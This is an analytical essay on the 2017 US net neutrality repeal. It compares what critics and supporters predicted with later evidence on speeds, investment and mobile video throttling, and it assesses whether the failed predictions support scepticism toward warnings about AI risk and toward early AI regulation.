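# Predictions of Harm from the 2017 Net Neutrality Repeal as an Argument About AI Risk

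## The 2017 repeal and what was predicted

Net neutrality is the principle that internet service providers (ISPs) should not block, slow or favour particular lawful content or services. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made the principle binding on ISPs in 2015 and voted to repeal its rules on December 14, 2017. Politicians, journalists, campaign groups and celebrities predicted that the repeal would seriously damage the internet. Advocates of light regulation have since cited those predictions as an example of needless alarm about technology, and some now use them to answer warnings about artificial intelligence. The strength of the example depends partly on what the critics predicted, and their predictions varied.

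### The 2015 rules

An ISP carries everything its customers send and receive, including services that compete with its own. In 2005 Madison River, a local telephone company, paid $15,000 and agreed to stop blocking Vonage, a service for making calls over the internet. In 2007 researchers caught Comcast, the largest US cable company, interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. The FCC ordered Comcast to stop, but a court overturned the order because the FCC could not point to a law that gave it the power to issue it. The FCC adopted new rules in 2010, but they failed in 2014, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve all customers without discrimination.

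In its 2015 Open Internet Order, the FCC reclassified broadband as a "telecommunications service" under Title II of the Communications Act, which allowed it to regulate ISPs as common carriers. The order banned ISPs from blocking lawful content, throttling (deliberately slowing) some kinds of traffic, or charging websites for faster delivery, a practice called paid prioritisation or a "fast lane". It also set a looser conduct standard for practices outside the bans and required ISPs to disclose how they managed their networks.

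Judges who upheld the 2015 order wrote in 2017 that its bans did not apply to an ISP that sold a filtered service, such as a limited selection of websites, instead of access to the whole internet, so long as it told customers what they were buying. Berin Szóka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, stressed this exemption in the Heritage Foundation's *What Will Dropping Net Neutrality Rules Mean for Internet Users?* (2018), a symposium of the repeal's supporters. The judges noted that no ISP had shown any interest in selling such a service, perhaps because subscribers would not want it.

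### What the repeal removed and kept

The repeal's official name is the Restoring Internet Freedom Order. Chairman Ajit Pai and Commissioners Michael O'Rielly and Brendan Carr voted for it, and Mignon Clyburn and Jessica Rosenworcel dissented (FCC, 2017). The majority returned broadband to the lightly regulated category of "information service" and removed the three bans and the looser conduct standard.

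The FCC's *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) kept the requirement that ISPs publish their network management practices, service performance and commercial terms. The majority found that this transparency was enough to protect the internet's openness, and that the costs of the conduct rules outweighed their benefits.

Enforcement moved largely to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency. The FTC has no jurisdiction over common carriers, so it lost authority over broadband under the 2015 order and regained it with the repeal. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If an ISP promises not to block websites and then blocks one, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception.

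Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor and leading academic defender of net neutrality, thought this left very little protection. In a December 2017 Vox interview with Eric Allen Been, van Schewick pointed out that the FTC had no rule against blocking or discrimination as such, so an ISP could block or slow a service as long as it told its customers. By van Schewick's figure, 51 percent of Americans had only one ISP to choose from, so they could not switch to another if theirs disclosed that it did this. The repeal's supporters answered that antitrust law and state consumer protection law still applied.

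The main dates in the federal history since 2015 are these:

- 2015: the FCC adopts the Open Internet Order, and the rules take effect in June.
- December 14, 2017: the FCC votes 3–2 to repeal them.
- June 11, 2018: the repeal takes effect, after the White House budget office approves the new disclosure rule.
- April 2024: the FCC, now with a Democratic majority, restores the Title II classification and the 2015 rules.
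- August 1, 2024: the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit stays the new order, so it never takes effect.
- January 2, 2025: the Sixth Circuit sets the order aside in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*.

The bans applied to ISPs for about three years, from June 2015 to June 2018. James Gattuso of the Heritage Foundation counted 30 months because he stopped counting at the repeal vote. The rules stayed in force for six months after the vote, so any test of the predictions has to start from June 2018.

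### Why the court struck down the 2024 rules

Under *Chevron* deference, a doctrine from a 1984 Supreme Court case, courts accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The D.C. Circuit used the doctrine to uphold the 2015 order and then, in 2019, the repeal, although the two relied on opposite readings of the same words. In June 2024, two months after the FCC restored the rules, the Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

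Judge Richard Griffin did so in the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the court's own caption for the *Ohio Telecom* case. The question was which of two statutory definitions fits broadband. Congress defined telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". It defined an information service as "the offering of a capability" for, among other things, acquiring, storing, processing or retrieving information via telecommunications.

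The FCC argued that an ISP is a conduit that merely connects people to the information services that companies like Netflix and Google offer. Griffin replied that the agency had skipped over the words "offering of a capability". Under his reading, an ISP qualifies if it gives customers the ability to retrieve what others have stored, even if it doesn't store or process anything itself. A connection to Netflix's servers provides that ability.

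The FCC objected that this would make telephone service an information service too, since a caller also retrieves information from the person at the other end. The court answered that "information" in the statute means something recorded, like data on a computer, whereas a telephone company only transmits speech that the callers are producing at that moment. The judges also cited the FCC's own practice of treating internet access as an information service from 1998 until 2015. They considered mobile broadband under a separate provision, where classification depends on whether a service connects with "the public switched network", and interpreted that phrase to mean the ten-digit telephone system.

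The earlier panel had relied on the "major questions" doctrine when it granted the stay. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle issues of vast economic and political significance. The judges who issued the ruling did not rely on it, and they did not consider how ISPs had behaved since 2018. The ruling concerns what the FCC may do under the present statute, so it is not evidence for either side in the argument over the predictions.

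In August 2025, the FCC (2025) published a rule that restored the pre-2024 text of its regulations and removed 41 rules or requirements. Four public interest groups that had joined the Sixth Circuit case on the agency's side, including Free Press and Public Knowledge, did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the August 8, 2025 deadline. According to Communications Daily's *Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling* (2025), they wanted to avoid a precedent that could bar future FCC rules. Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, another of the four, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) that the ruling conflicts with those of two other circuits and that the groups expect to bring the issue to the Court in a later case.

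Congress could settle the matter by amending the Act, and Rosenworcel, then chairwoman of the FCC, urged it to do so on the day of the ruling (Alabama Public Radio, 2025), but it has not. In March 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the thirty-year history of the Telecommunications Act, at which Matt Wood of Free Press Action testified. That August the technology writer Karl Bode (2026), a long-standing supporter of the rules, called net neutrality "dead as a doornail". Only state law remains. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *No More Deference* (2025) that the FCC probably could not override it, because an agency without authority over a subject cannot stop states from regulating it.

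### What the critics predicted

Most surviving lists of the predictions come from people who thought them absurd. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published one on the day the repeal took effect. Pai compiled another for National Review's *The Death of the Internet, Five Years Later* (2023). R Street's list is more useful because it reproduces whole tweets with their dates, while Pai mostly quotes fragments. Will Kaback is less hostile in *Whatever happened to net neutrality?*, a 2026 retrospective for the newsletter Tangle, but he also uses short quotations.

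The full wording of a prediction sometimes differs from later accounts of it. According to Pai, the street artist Banksy and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, forecast that people would pay $1.99 for each Google search or buy applications in packages. In the tweet that the R Street Institute reproduces, Khanna wrote that providers in Portugal were "starting to split the net into packages" and left readers to draw the conclusion for the United States. The institute objected in 2018 that Portugal had its own net neutrality rules, so its packages were poor evidence of what would happen without them.

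Pai also describes the critics as "confident and clear", which is true of only some of them. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, called censorship "inevitable", but other entries in the same list are hedged. Free Press wrote that ISPs "could block speech", and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote that "we might be forced to pay fees" for fair treatment of its video and other high-bandwidth traffic. These hedged statements warn of a risk, so a few years without the harm do not refute them, though a long run of such years makes the risk look smaller.

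Leaving the hedges aside, the critics made three kinds of prediction, and they differ in what would count as evidence against them.

People remember the predictions of collapse, such as the end of "the internet as we know it" or the Senate Democrats' tweet warning that without net neutrality "you'll get the internet one word at a time", with each word on its own line. These were slogans in a campaign to stop or reverse the repeal. The tweet literally predicts extremely slow connections, but the Senate Democrats presumably meant that ISPs would hold customers to ransom, which is not specific enough for anyone to check whether it happened.

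Other critics named specific practices, such as blocking, fast lanes, fees for reaching subscribers, websites sold in packages and higher prices. Van Schewick gave the fullest argument for expecting them, using examples from Europe. The Dutch company KPN was losing income from text messages as customers moved to WhatsApp, so it intended to drop messaging apps from its ordinary plans and sell access to them as an extra. A German ISP had blocked websites that criticised it. Van Schewick considered both companies' markets more competitive than the American one, so competition could not be relied on to prevent the same behaviour in the United States. However, much of what van Schewick told Been was about what the law would let ISPs do, and such claims can be true even if no ISP does those things.

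The third kind is slow erosion, a gradual tilt towards large companies in which small websites pay more to reach readers and new firms fail to find investors. A forecast from April 2018 added that ISPs would wait before acting. If so, both sides should expect calm in the first years, and that calm does little to show which side is right. But unless the forecaster says how long the wait will last, no amount of calm can count against the forecast.

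The table lists the main predictions in these groups. A prediction counts as checkable if an observer could have said in advance what would show it was false.

| Kind | Who and when | Prediction | By what date | Checkable? | Where the words survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | CNN, December 2017 | "End of the internet as we know it" | None | No; the phrase has no measure | Quoted by Heritage Foundation and Kaback |
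| Collapse | Alyssa Milano, actor, November 29, 2017 | Pai's plan would "kill" net neutrality "and the internet as we know it" | None | No | Tweet in R Street Institute |
| Collapse | Senate Democrats, February 27, 2018 | The internet "one word at a time" | None | Only if read literally, as a forecast of speeds | Tweet in R Street Institute |
| Collapse | Jack Moore, GQ, 2017 | Repeal "will ruin the internet forever" | None | No | Quoted by Kaback |
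| Specific practices | Ro Khanna, October 27, 2017 | ISPs would sell the internet in packages (implied, from Portugal) | None | Yes, from the plans ISPs sell | Tweet in R Street Institute |
| Specific practices | Cher, singer, November 22, 2017 | ISPs would choose what people see; service slower and dearer | None | Yes for speeds and prices; their cause is harder to establish | Tweet in R Street Institute |
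| Specific practices | Barbara van Schewick, December 2017 | ISPs free to block, to charge websites for access to subscribers and to sell fast lanes | When the order takes effect | Yes; the legal freedom at once, its use by watching ISPs | Interview by Been |
| Specific practices | Senator Chuck Schumer, 2017 | The internet would become "a toll road" | None | Partly; fees are visible if companies disclose them | Quoted by Kaback |
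| Specific practices | GLAAD, date not given | Censorship of LGBTQ people "inevitable" | None | Yes for blocked sites; "inevitable" has no end date | Quoted in National Review |
| Slow erosion | Rolling Stone, by April 2018 | Higher prices, less variety, an advantage for the largest companies over newcomers | None | Prices yes; the rest only against an estimate of what the rules would have preserved | Quoted by Heritage Foundation |
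| Slow erosion | Barbara van Schewick, December 2017 | Uncertainty would chill investment in startups | Immediately after the vote | In principle, from investment figures; the repeal's share is hard to isolate | Interview by Been |
| Slow erosion | A New York Times columnist, date not given | The free internet was already "dying a slow death", and repeal would finish it | None | No | Quoted in National Review |

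Only van Schewick's predictions include a date. The most famous predictions are also the hardest to check, so critics can call them false because the internet still works, and defenders can reply that nobody meant them literally.

### What the repeal's supporters predicted

Supporters of the repeal also made predictions. The majority at the FCC concluded that a return to light regulation "will facilitate critical broadband investment and innovation", because ISPs would face less uncertainty and lower compliance costs. This prediction rested on a claim that the 2015 rules had already depressed investment. Robert McDowell, a former FCC commissioner, told the Heritage Foundation that capital spending by wireless companies had fallen from $32.1 billion in 2015 to $26.4 billion in 2016, a drop of 17.8 percent. Randolph May, who runs the Free State Foundation, a think tank, cited its estimate that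 spending at the 16 largest ISPs had fallen by $5.6 billion since 2015. Neither figure separates the effect of the rules from other causes, such as the timing of spending on a new generation of mobile networks. None of the symposium's five contributors predicted the size or timing of the recovery.

They were more definite about ordinary users. When asked what the repeal would mean for them, Larry Downes of Georgetown University began, "The short answer is nothing." Gattuso thought users were unlikely to notice the change, and wrote that websites would not go dark and prices would not rise. Gattuso did expect a long-run benefit, because ISPs would keep investing and congestion that the rules would have caused "will not materialize". That benefit is as hard to observe as the slow erosion that critics predicted, since measuring either requires estimating how the internet would have developed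 if the rules had stayed.

The two camps disagreed about why American ISPs had mostly left traffic alone before 2015. Van Schewick credited the FCC, which had made clear under chairmen of both parties that it would not tolerate interference. Szóka answered that the agency had no enforceable rules until 2015 and that the internet flourished anyway. Downes credited competition and the growing bargaining power of the big content companies, which an ISP could not risk offending. The repeal removed what had kept ISPs in check if van Schewick was right, whereas Szóka's and Downes's explanations implied that the rules had made no difference.

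Szóka also made the symposium's most precise prediction, which was about the law. Szóka expected opponents to sue over the repeal and the FCC to win because courts deferred to agencies. The next Democratic chairman would then use the same deference to take the powers back. Szóka saw two ways to end this cycle. Congress could write the core of net neutrality into a statute and bar the FCC from going further, or the Supreme Court could rule that broad internet regulation was a major question that required clear authorization from Congress.

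## The case for treating the failed predictions as a lesson for AI

Opponents of the 2015 rules used the net neutrality predictions to support an older argument that alarm about new technology leads to bad law. Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, made that argument at length in 2013.

### Two defaults for new technology

Thierer's argument starts with who bears the burden of proof. *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), a law review article, defines the precautionary principle as a policy of keeping people from using an innovation until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Thierer prefers permissionless innovation, under which people may build and sell new things without asking first, and the law deals with harms once someone has shown them. Thierer's 2014 book (revised in 2016) takes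 the term as its title. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal essay that argues against hasty legislation, cites the book and quotes Thierer's complaint about policy "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

Few regulators demand proof of complete safety, and Thierer's scale of responses to risk includes milder steps. Prohibition is the most severe response, followed by anticipatory regulation, such as licensing or restrictive default settings, and then "resiliency", which means education, labelling and tools that help people protect themselves. The 2015 net neutrality rules count as anticipatory regulation on this scale. Their conduct standard left companies unsure what it allowed, and the FCC spent nearly a year investigating zero rating, which means not counting chosen services towards a customer's data cap. A post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog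 that publishes Thierer, described the message to companies as "20 years of permissionless innovation for the Internet was long enough".

Thierer objects to precaution mainly because it stops people from learning by experiment. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, privacy advocates campaigned to stop it from scanning messages to choose advertisements. Policymakers did not act, users got used to the idea, and about 425 million people were using the service by mid-2012. Thierer argues that the public might never have had Gmail if the critics had won.

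### How a technopanic works

Thierer uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political or academic reaction to a new technology or medium. People who argue this way usually describe a frightening situation, claim that some choice will cause it, and conclude that people should not be allowed to make that choice. Thierer finds that their evidence for the first two steps is often thin, and that they ignore milder remedies.

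For example, politicians feared in 2006 that predators were using MySpace, then a popular social network, to find children. A bill to ban social networks in schools and libraries passed the House with 410 votes but died in the Senate. Yet a 2002 study for the Justice Department had estimated that only 115 of about 150,200 child abductions fit the stereotype of a stranger taking a child far away.

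Another of Thierer's cases is much closer to net neutrality, because critics feared that one company would control both people's internet connections and what they saw online. When the internet company AOL and the media group Time Warner announced their merger in early 2000, one columnist wrote of "ministries of propaganda" and "new totalitarianisms". The merged company reported a $54 billion loss in April 2002 and dropped AOL from its name the following year. As the deal fell apart, journalists paid little attention to the earlier warnings. Thierer concluded that critics who inflate threats "are rarely held accountable when their panicky predictions fail to come to pass".

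These cases show that experts and legislators can badly misjudge a new technology, but not how often they do, because Thierer collected false alarms and did not count the warnings that proved right. Thierer also did not claim that technology is harmless. The article lists lost trust among the harms of false alarms, because people who stop listening to warnings may miss a real danger.

### Net neutrality as an example

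Thierer applied this account to net neutrality in October 2019, in a short post on Technology Liberation Front. Thierer wrote that the debate proved there is "no downside to gloom-and-doomism as a rhetorical strategy". Pundits who forecast disaster get media exposure, and journalists still consult them and call them "experts" after their predictions fail. Thierer guessed that these pundits keep their standing because people think they mean well.

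The post does not mention AI, but its argument about incentives could apply there. One wrong forecast about broadband would be little evidence about any other technology. If Thierer is right, however, the forecasters went wrong because they gain from sounding the alarm whether or not the danger is real. The same incentive exists for other technologies, so alarms about them are also weak evidence of danger. Thierer did not compare the careers of accurate and inaccurate forecasters, so the incentive is plausible but unmeasured.

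At least one critic of regulation made a competing forecast. An op-ed writer guessed in 2017 that the repeal would be uneventful and claimed vindication two years later in the C.D. Howe Institute's *The net neutrality fanatics were wrong* (2019). If no serious harm followed, that guess was more accurate than the predictions of harm.

Critics of the repeal had little to say when the FCC moved to bring the rules back. In the R Street Institute's *Battle Continues on Net Neutrality, Though Quieter Than the Past*, the institute's Jonathan Cannon, a former FCC aide, took this to mean that they knew "their fear campaign was nonsense". They may also have been tired of the subject, or confident of winning a vote that their side controlled.

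Other writers applied the lesson beyond broadband. *One Year Ago Today, the FCC Killed the Internet*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, told readers to remember the predictions whenever someone called for new laws to save the internet, including antitrust action against Google and Facebook. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, grouped the predictions with failed warnings about corporate mergers and complained that officials do not change their minds when such warnings fail.

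The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar point in a January 2025 newspaper column, after the Sixth Circuit ruling. Cowen thought the whole debate had been inconsequential and told readers to be wary of forecasts of disaster, but did not mention AI. Cowen attributed the quiet outcome to ISPs expanding capacity enough that they did not need to ration it among services, an explanation specific to broadband. American Compass' podcast *The Net Neutrality Panic with Ajit Pai* (2026) does bring up AI, but its description only lists AI with broadband and 5G as newly important to growth and national power.

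### The step to AI

Trey Price, a policy analyst at the American Consumer Institute, a nonprofit research group, explicitly connected the two debates in *The Future of Technology is Tough to Predict* (2024). Critics had feared various harms from ISPs, but Price wrote that "none of these dreaded outcomes ever materialized" and that the AI debate "is following a similar pattern". In Price's account, a vocal minority wants burdensome rules to prevent harms that range from lost jobs and deepfakes to human extinction. Price advised lawmakers to be humble about the future and to rely on "ex-post" regulation, meaning rules made after harm is proven.

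Price gives 2015, the year the FCC adopted the rules, as the year it decided to repeal them, though a later sentence gives the correct year, 2017. This error does not affect the argument. The more important problem is the lack of evidence that none of the harms occurred, since the comparison with AI depends on that claim.

Price also argues for waiting because AI changes too quickly for anyone to write good rules in advance, and points out that the European Union had to amend its AI Act to cover systems like ChatGPT. This argument would count against early regulation even if every prediction about net neutrality had come true. Price concedes that the AI debate is "different in some important ways" but does not say what they are.

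Thierer has written far more about AI than Price has, and he gives similar advice based on a different argument. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Thierer replied in the Technology Liberation Front's blog archive *Moral Panics* (2023). *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gives a fuller treatment and applies the 2013 definition of a technopanic to AI. It does not mention net neutrality. Its precedents include early fear of electricity, opposition to nuclear power, and a 1951 forecast by the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

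Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the end of the twentieth century unless a single world government took control of all major weapons. No such government formed, and humanity survived. His forecast is easier to judge than most net neutrality predictions because it had a deadline and an unmistakable outcome.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also had to explain why AI companies warn the public about the dangers of their own product, which ISPs did not do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The primer treats such statements as marketing, because they imply that the product is powerful. It explains warnings from outside the industry partly by funding, citing the nearly half a billion dollars that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy put into training people to work on the risk. It also cites interviews with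 early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse.

Such motives are a good reason to check a warning, but a person who profits from a warning can still be right. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that "algorithmic systems can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. They also call the backlash against AI unprecedented, since nobody accused Mark Zuckerberg of wiping out humanity during the earlier backlash against social media. That claim fits poorly with the idea that alarm about AI repeats a familiar pattern.

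### Thierer's policy for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), testimony to a congressional committee, Thierer asked for "patience and humility" and a "learning period moratorium", a temporary halt to new AI-specific rules. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), comments to a House working group, Thierer more specifically asked Congress either to override state and local AI rules that burden interstate commerce or to pause new ones. State legislators and others had introduced 743 AI bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025.

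At a minimum, the pause would block state laws that regulate the power or capabilities of the most advanced models, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Existing law would still apply to AI. Thierer argued that the delay would give small companies and open-source developers room to grow and let policymakers learn "by testing predictions and policies before advancing new rules". Under this plan, the government would hold back rules on AI and watch for harm, somewhat as it did with broadband under the repeal.

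Thierer repeated the proposal to a House subcommittee in May 2025, in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, and backed a moratorium that the full committee had just approved. Thierer argued that regulators could already act under consumer protection, civil rights and product defect law. That September, in *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Thierer urged Congress to write a national framework promptly. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, the hearing dealt with how federal law could override differing state rules. In January 2026 Thierer signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) on the same issue.

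Neither the April 2025 comments nor the May testimony mentions net neutrality. Thierer's example of successful internet policy is the 1990s, when Congress left online companies largely free and American firms came to lead the world. Thierer therefore links broadband to AI through the general account of technopanics, while Price makes the link explicitly.

### The argument in steps

Price's comparison is more persuasive with Thierer's account of incentives added to it. The combined argument has five premises:

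1. Prominent people confidently predicted that repealing the net neutrality rules would do serious harm.
2. The FCC repealed the rules, and the harm did not come.
3. The forecasters went wrong partly because alarm attracts attention and a failed forecast costs them nothing, and the same incentives exist in debates about other technologies.
4. Many warnings about AI come from people with those incentives and concern harms that have not happened yet.
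5. Rules written in advance block useful inventions and soon go out of date, while existing law and later rules can deal with the harms that do appear.

Advocates could draw three conclusions from these premises, and each claims more than the one before:

- People should distrust confident forecasts of harm from AI.
- Lawmakers should prefer rules made after someone has shown harm.
- AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

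The first four premises are enough to support distrust of the forecasters. Thierer and Cowen recommend such distrust for technology policy in general, and Price uses net neutrality to extend it to AI. Thierer applies it to optimists too. An appendix to the 2024 testimony cites the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960s prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. But the same testimony also cites forecasts that AI will add trillions of dollars to the world economy, and consistent distrust would apply to those as well.

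The conclusion that later rules are better also requires the fifth premise, including its assumption that governments can still correct a harm once they can see it. Price and Thierer both hold this conclusion, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues tell policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". One can accept the conclusion without believing that the warnings are false. Thierer also leaves room for new law, and mentions a bill against non-consensual deepfake images, a harm that had already appeared.

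The five premises do not establish that catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who learns that a warning is unreliable should return to their estimate from before they heard it, which might be low or high. Price suggests that the harms "may never materialize" but also calls the future of technology "impossible to predict", which rules out confidence that AI will be safe. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues come closest to concluding that catastrophe is unlikely, but they base their optimism on the history of nuclear weapons rather than on net neutrality. They argue that humanity has managed the nuclear risk so far and is much more likely to succeed with AI, which is not a weapon, although they then deny that they are comparing the two risks.

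## What happened after the repeal, and why

Price's claim that none of the feared harms occurred is only partly true. The internet did not collapse. ISPs did adopt some of the practices that critics named, but they began while the federal rules were still in force. Hardly anyone has measured the slow erosion that critics feared. The two sides also disagree about why ISPs avoided the worst practices, which affects how much anyone can learn from the outcome.

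### Speeds and prices

In National Review, Pai answered the predictions of collapse with figures from Ookla, a company that runs a popular speed test. Pai reported that average fixed-line download speeds in the United States rose from 93.98 megabits per second (Mbps) in June 2018 to 269.28 Mbps in June 2023, and called this "287 percent faster". The new speed is 287 percent of the old one, so it is 187 percent faster. Pai made the same mistake with mobile speeds, which rose from 27.47 to 156.51 Mbps, an increase of 470 percent, not 570. Speeds still rose substantially, so any literal forecast that the internet would arrive one word at a time was wrong.

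The speed figures are much weaker evidence of what the repeal did. Fixed-line speeds grew by about 23 percent a year, but they were growing before 2018 too, and mobile carriers introduced 5G during the same five years. To credit the repeal, Pai would have to show that speeds grew faster than they would have under the 2015 rules.

Pai's only international comparison comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when a European commissioner asked streaming services to cut video to standard definition. Pai partly blamed Europe's strict net neutrality rules, which he said had discouraged investment. But the commissioner made the request as a precaution, fearing a strain on the networks, so it does not show how much traffic they could have carried. Cher and Rolling Stone had also predicted higher prices, but Pai gives no price figures.

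### Investment

The FCC majority had promised more investment, and Pai noted that residential fibre construction reached a record in 2022. Economists disagree about whether the 2015 rules had reduced investment.

In theory, letting ISPs sell priority to websites could increase or decrease their investment in network capacity. The extra revenue gives them a reason to expand. But websites pay for priority to avoid congestion, so adding capacity may lower the price they will pay. In one of the earliest economic models of the question, Choi and Kim (2010) found the net effect ambiguous for this reason.

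According to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, George Ford, an economist who opposed the rules, estimated that telecommunications investment between 2011 and 2015 was 20 to 30 percent lower than expected, a shortfall of about $30 billion to $40 billion a year. He used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected industry with the change in industries that the policy did not touch. Most of the period he studied came before the 2015 rules, so the loss would have to come mainly from the threat of Title II.

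Hooton's *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* used the same method and found no effect from either the 2010 or the 2015 rules. The data came from companies' quarterly filings between early 2009 and September 2018. The sample included 8,577 companies, 270 of them in telecommunications, according to Quartz's *Researcher says the FCC’s central argument for repealing net neutrality*. Hooton counted newly incurred capital spending because a company's current spending often reflects decisions it made years earlier.

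The Phoenix Center, a think tank whose research the FCC majority had relied on, pointed out that Hooton was chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group that supported Title II. Writing for the ISPs' trade group, Brogan (2019) argued in *Study Fails to Show Utility Regulation Does Not Affect Broadband Investment* that Hooton's data do not measure capital investment. Hooton's series also ends less than four months after the repeal took effect, too early to show whether a boom followed.

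The best evidence that net neutrality rules reduce investment comes from abroad. In *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022) studied 32 developed countries from 2000 to 2021, measuring investment by new fibre connections instead of money spent. The state of a country's broadband market might influence whether its government adopts rules, so they used political factors, such as the government's orientation and the spread of similar rules in other countries, to isolate changes in regulation that the market had not caused. They found that strict rules significantly slowed fibre construction.

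This method works only if the political factors do not affect fibre in some other way, and they might, since a government that favours intervention may also subsidise networks. Briglauer and colleagues also did not assess whether the rules made people better or worse off overall. Still, their result gives the repeal's supporters a better argument than the fall in spending they cited in 2017. Fibre construction grew after the repeal, as its supporters had hoped, but none of these three studies shows how much of that growth the repeal caused.

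### Slower video on phones

Average speeds cannot show whether an ISP slows particular services. Researchers built a phone app called Wehe to detect this. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki et al., 2019) covers 1,045,413 tests that 126,249 users ran between January 2018 and January 2019. More than 650,000 of the tests were in the United States.

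The researchers recorded the traffic of seven services, including Netflix, YouTube and Skype. Wehe sends each recording between the phone and the researchers' server twice, once in its original form and once with every bit inverted. Both copies have the same size and timing, but the ISP's equipment can recognise the service only in the original. If the original repeatedly transfers more slowly, the ISP is probably treating that service differently.

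A weak signal could produce the same result in a single test, so Li and colleagues pooled the tests of each service on each ISP. They looked for speeds clustered around a fixed value, a pattern that random congestion would not produce. They also tested prepaid SIM cards from the four largest US carriers in their laboratory and got matching results.

Nearly every major US mobile carrier slowed video, often to 1.5 Mbps. Researchers measured at least 20 Mbps on the same networks with a general speed test, so the averages Pai cites could rise while Netflix stayed slow. Kharif (2019) reported in *You're Not Imagining Online Video Throttling on Your Phone* that AT&T slowed Netflix in 70 percent of tests and YouTube in 74 percent. Northeastern University, where some of the researchers worked, gave T-Mobile's rates as 61 percent for Netflix, 67 percent for YouTube and 51 percent for Amazon Prime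 Video. Carriers had said they slowed video to prevent congestion, but the tests showed that they also slowed it at night.

AT&T denied throttling by content and complained that Wehe did not account for the plans and settings customers had chosen. The complaint has some merit, because Li and colleagues could not see which plan each user had. AT&T customers could turn off the company's video limit, and some carriers sold more expensive plans with better video.

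The tests are weaker evidence that carriers were favouring some video companies over others. AT&T slowed Prime Video only when Amazon did not encrypt it, which suggests that AT&T's equipment had failed to recognise the encrypted video. David Choffnes, one of the researchers, told Kharif that such errors could explain the differences between services.

All the US carriers that throttled had started before June 2018, even though the federal ban was still in force, and most kept the same policies afterwards. The repeal therefore did not start the throttling. However, the data begin five weeks after the FCC's vote, so some carriers may have started because they expected the ban to end. In France, where throttling is illegal, the researchers detected none on mobile networks, so a ban may work if companies expect the regulator to enforce it.

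Evidence from home broadband gave the critics less support. Li and colleagues did not detect throttling at Comcast or most other fixed-line ISPs. Wehe detects only throttling triggered by the content of traffic, so it would miss a slow connection between an ISP and a video company.

### Blocking, fast lanes and zero rating

Karl Bode, a critic of the ISPs, accepted that they had generally avoided blocking whole websites or competitors. About four years after the vote, he listed subtler violations in Techdirt's *Dumb Telecom Take Of The Week*. AT&T used data caps to disadvantage rival streaming services, Verizon charged extra for high-definition video, and CenturyLink briefly cut off internet access to show customers an advertisement. His list includes no case of a website paying an ISP for faster delivery.

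Fast lanes might not have hurt users. Naghizadeh, Joe-Wong and Chiang (2020), in *Paid Prioritization with Content Competition*, modelled a single ISP selling priority to competing services and found that users could benefit if the ISP did not slow traffic from services that had not paid. If it did, those services would lose users and income, much as critics feared.

Zero rating is a better example of what critics feared. In 2016 AT&T stopped counting video from DirecTV, which it owned, towards its customers' data caps, while Netflix and YouTube still counted. In Stanford CIS's *What happened to the internet without net neutrality?*, van Schewick compared such changes to slowly heating the water around a frog that does not notice. But AT&T's offer, like the throttling, began while the federal rules were in force. Zero rating has since become common on mobile networks but is rare on fixed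 lines, according to *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026).

Testing the prediction of slow erosion requires different evidence, such as how many new online services failed or never started because of the repeal. Briglauer and colleagues found too few studies of online innovation to reach a conclusion. Briglauer later told the FCC's supporters, in *For the FCC, a Cautionary Tale of EU 'Open Internet' Rules*, that no empirical evidence supports the predictions of net neutrality advocates. Evidence of slow erosion may be missing because so few people have looked for it.

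### State laws and the threat of new rules

Bode argued that ISPs behaved fairly well after the repeal because several states passed their own net neutrality laws and because ISPs did not want to give a future FCC a reason to restore the federal rules.

The FCC had tried to bar states from making their own rules, but in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) the D.C. Circuit struck down that bar while upholding the repeal itself. California had passed the strongest of the state laws, SB 822, in 2018, but legal challenges delayed its enforcement until 2021. The law's bans are similar to the federal ones of 2015, as Slashdot's *Will California Gut Its Net Neutrality Law* (2026) noted.

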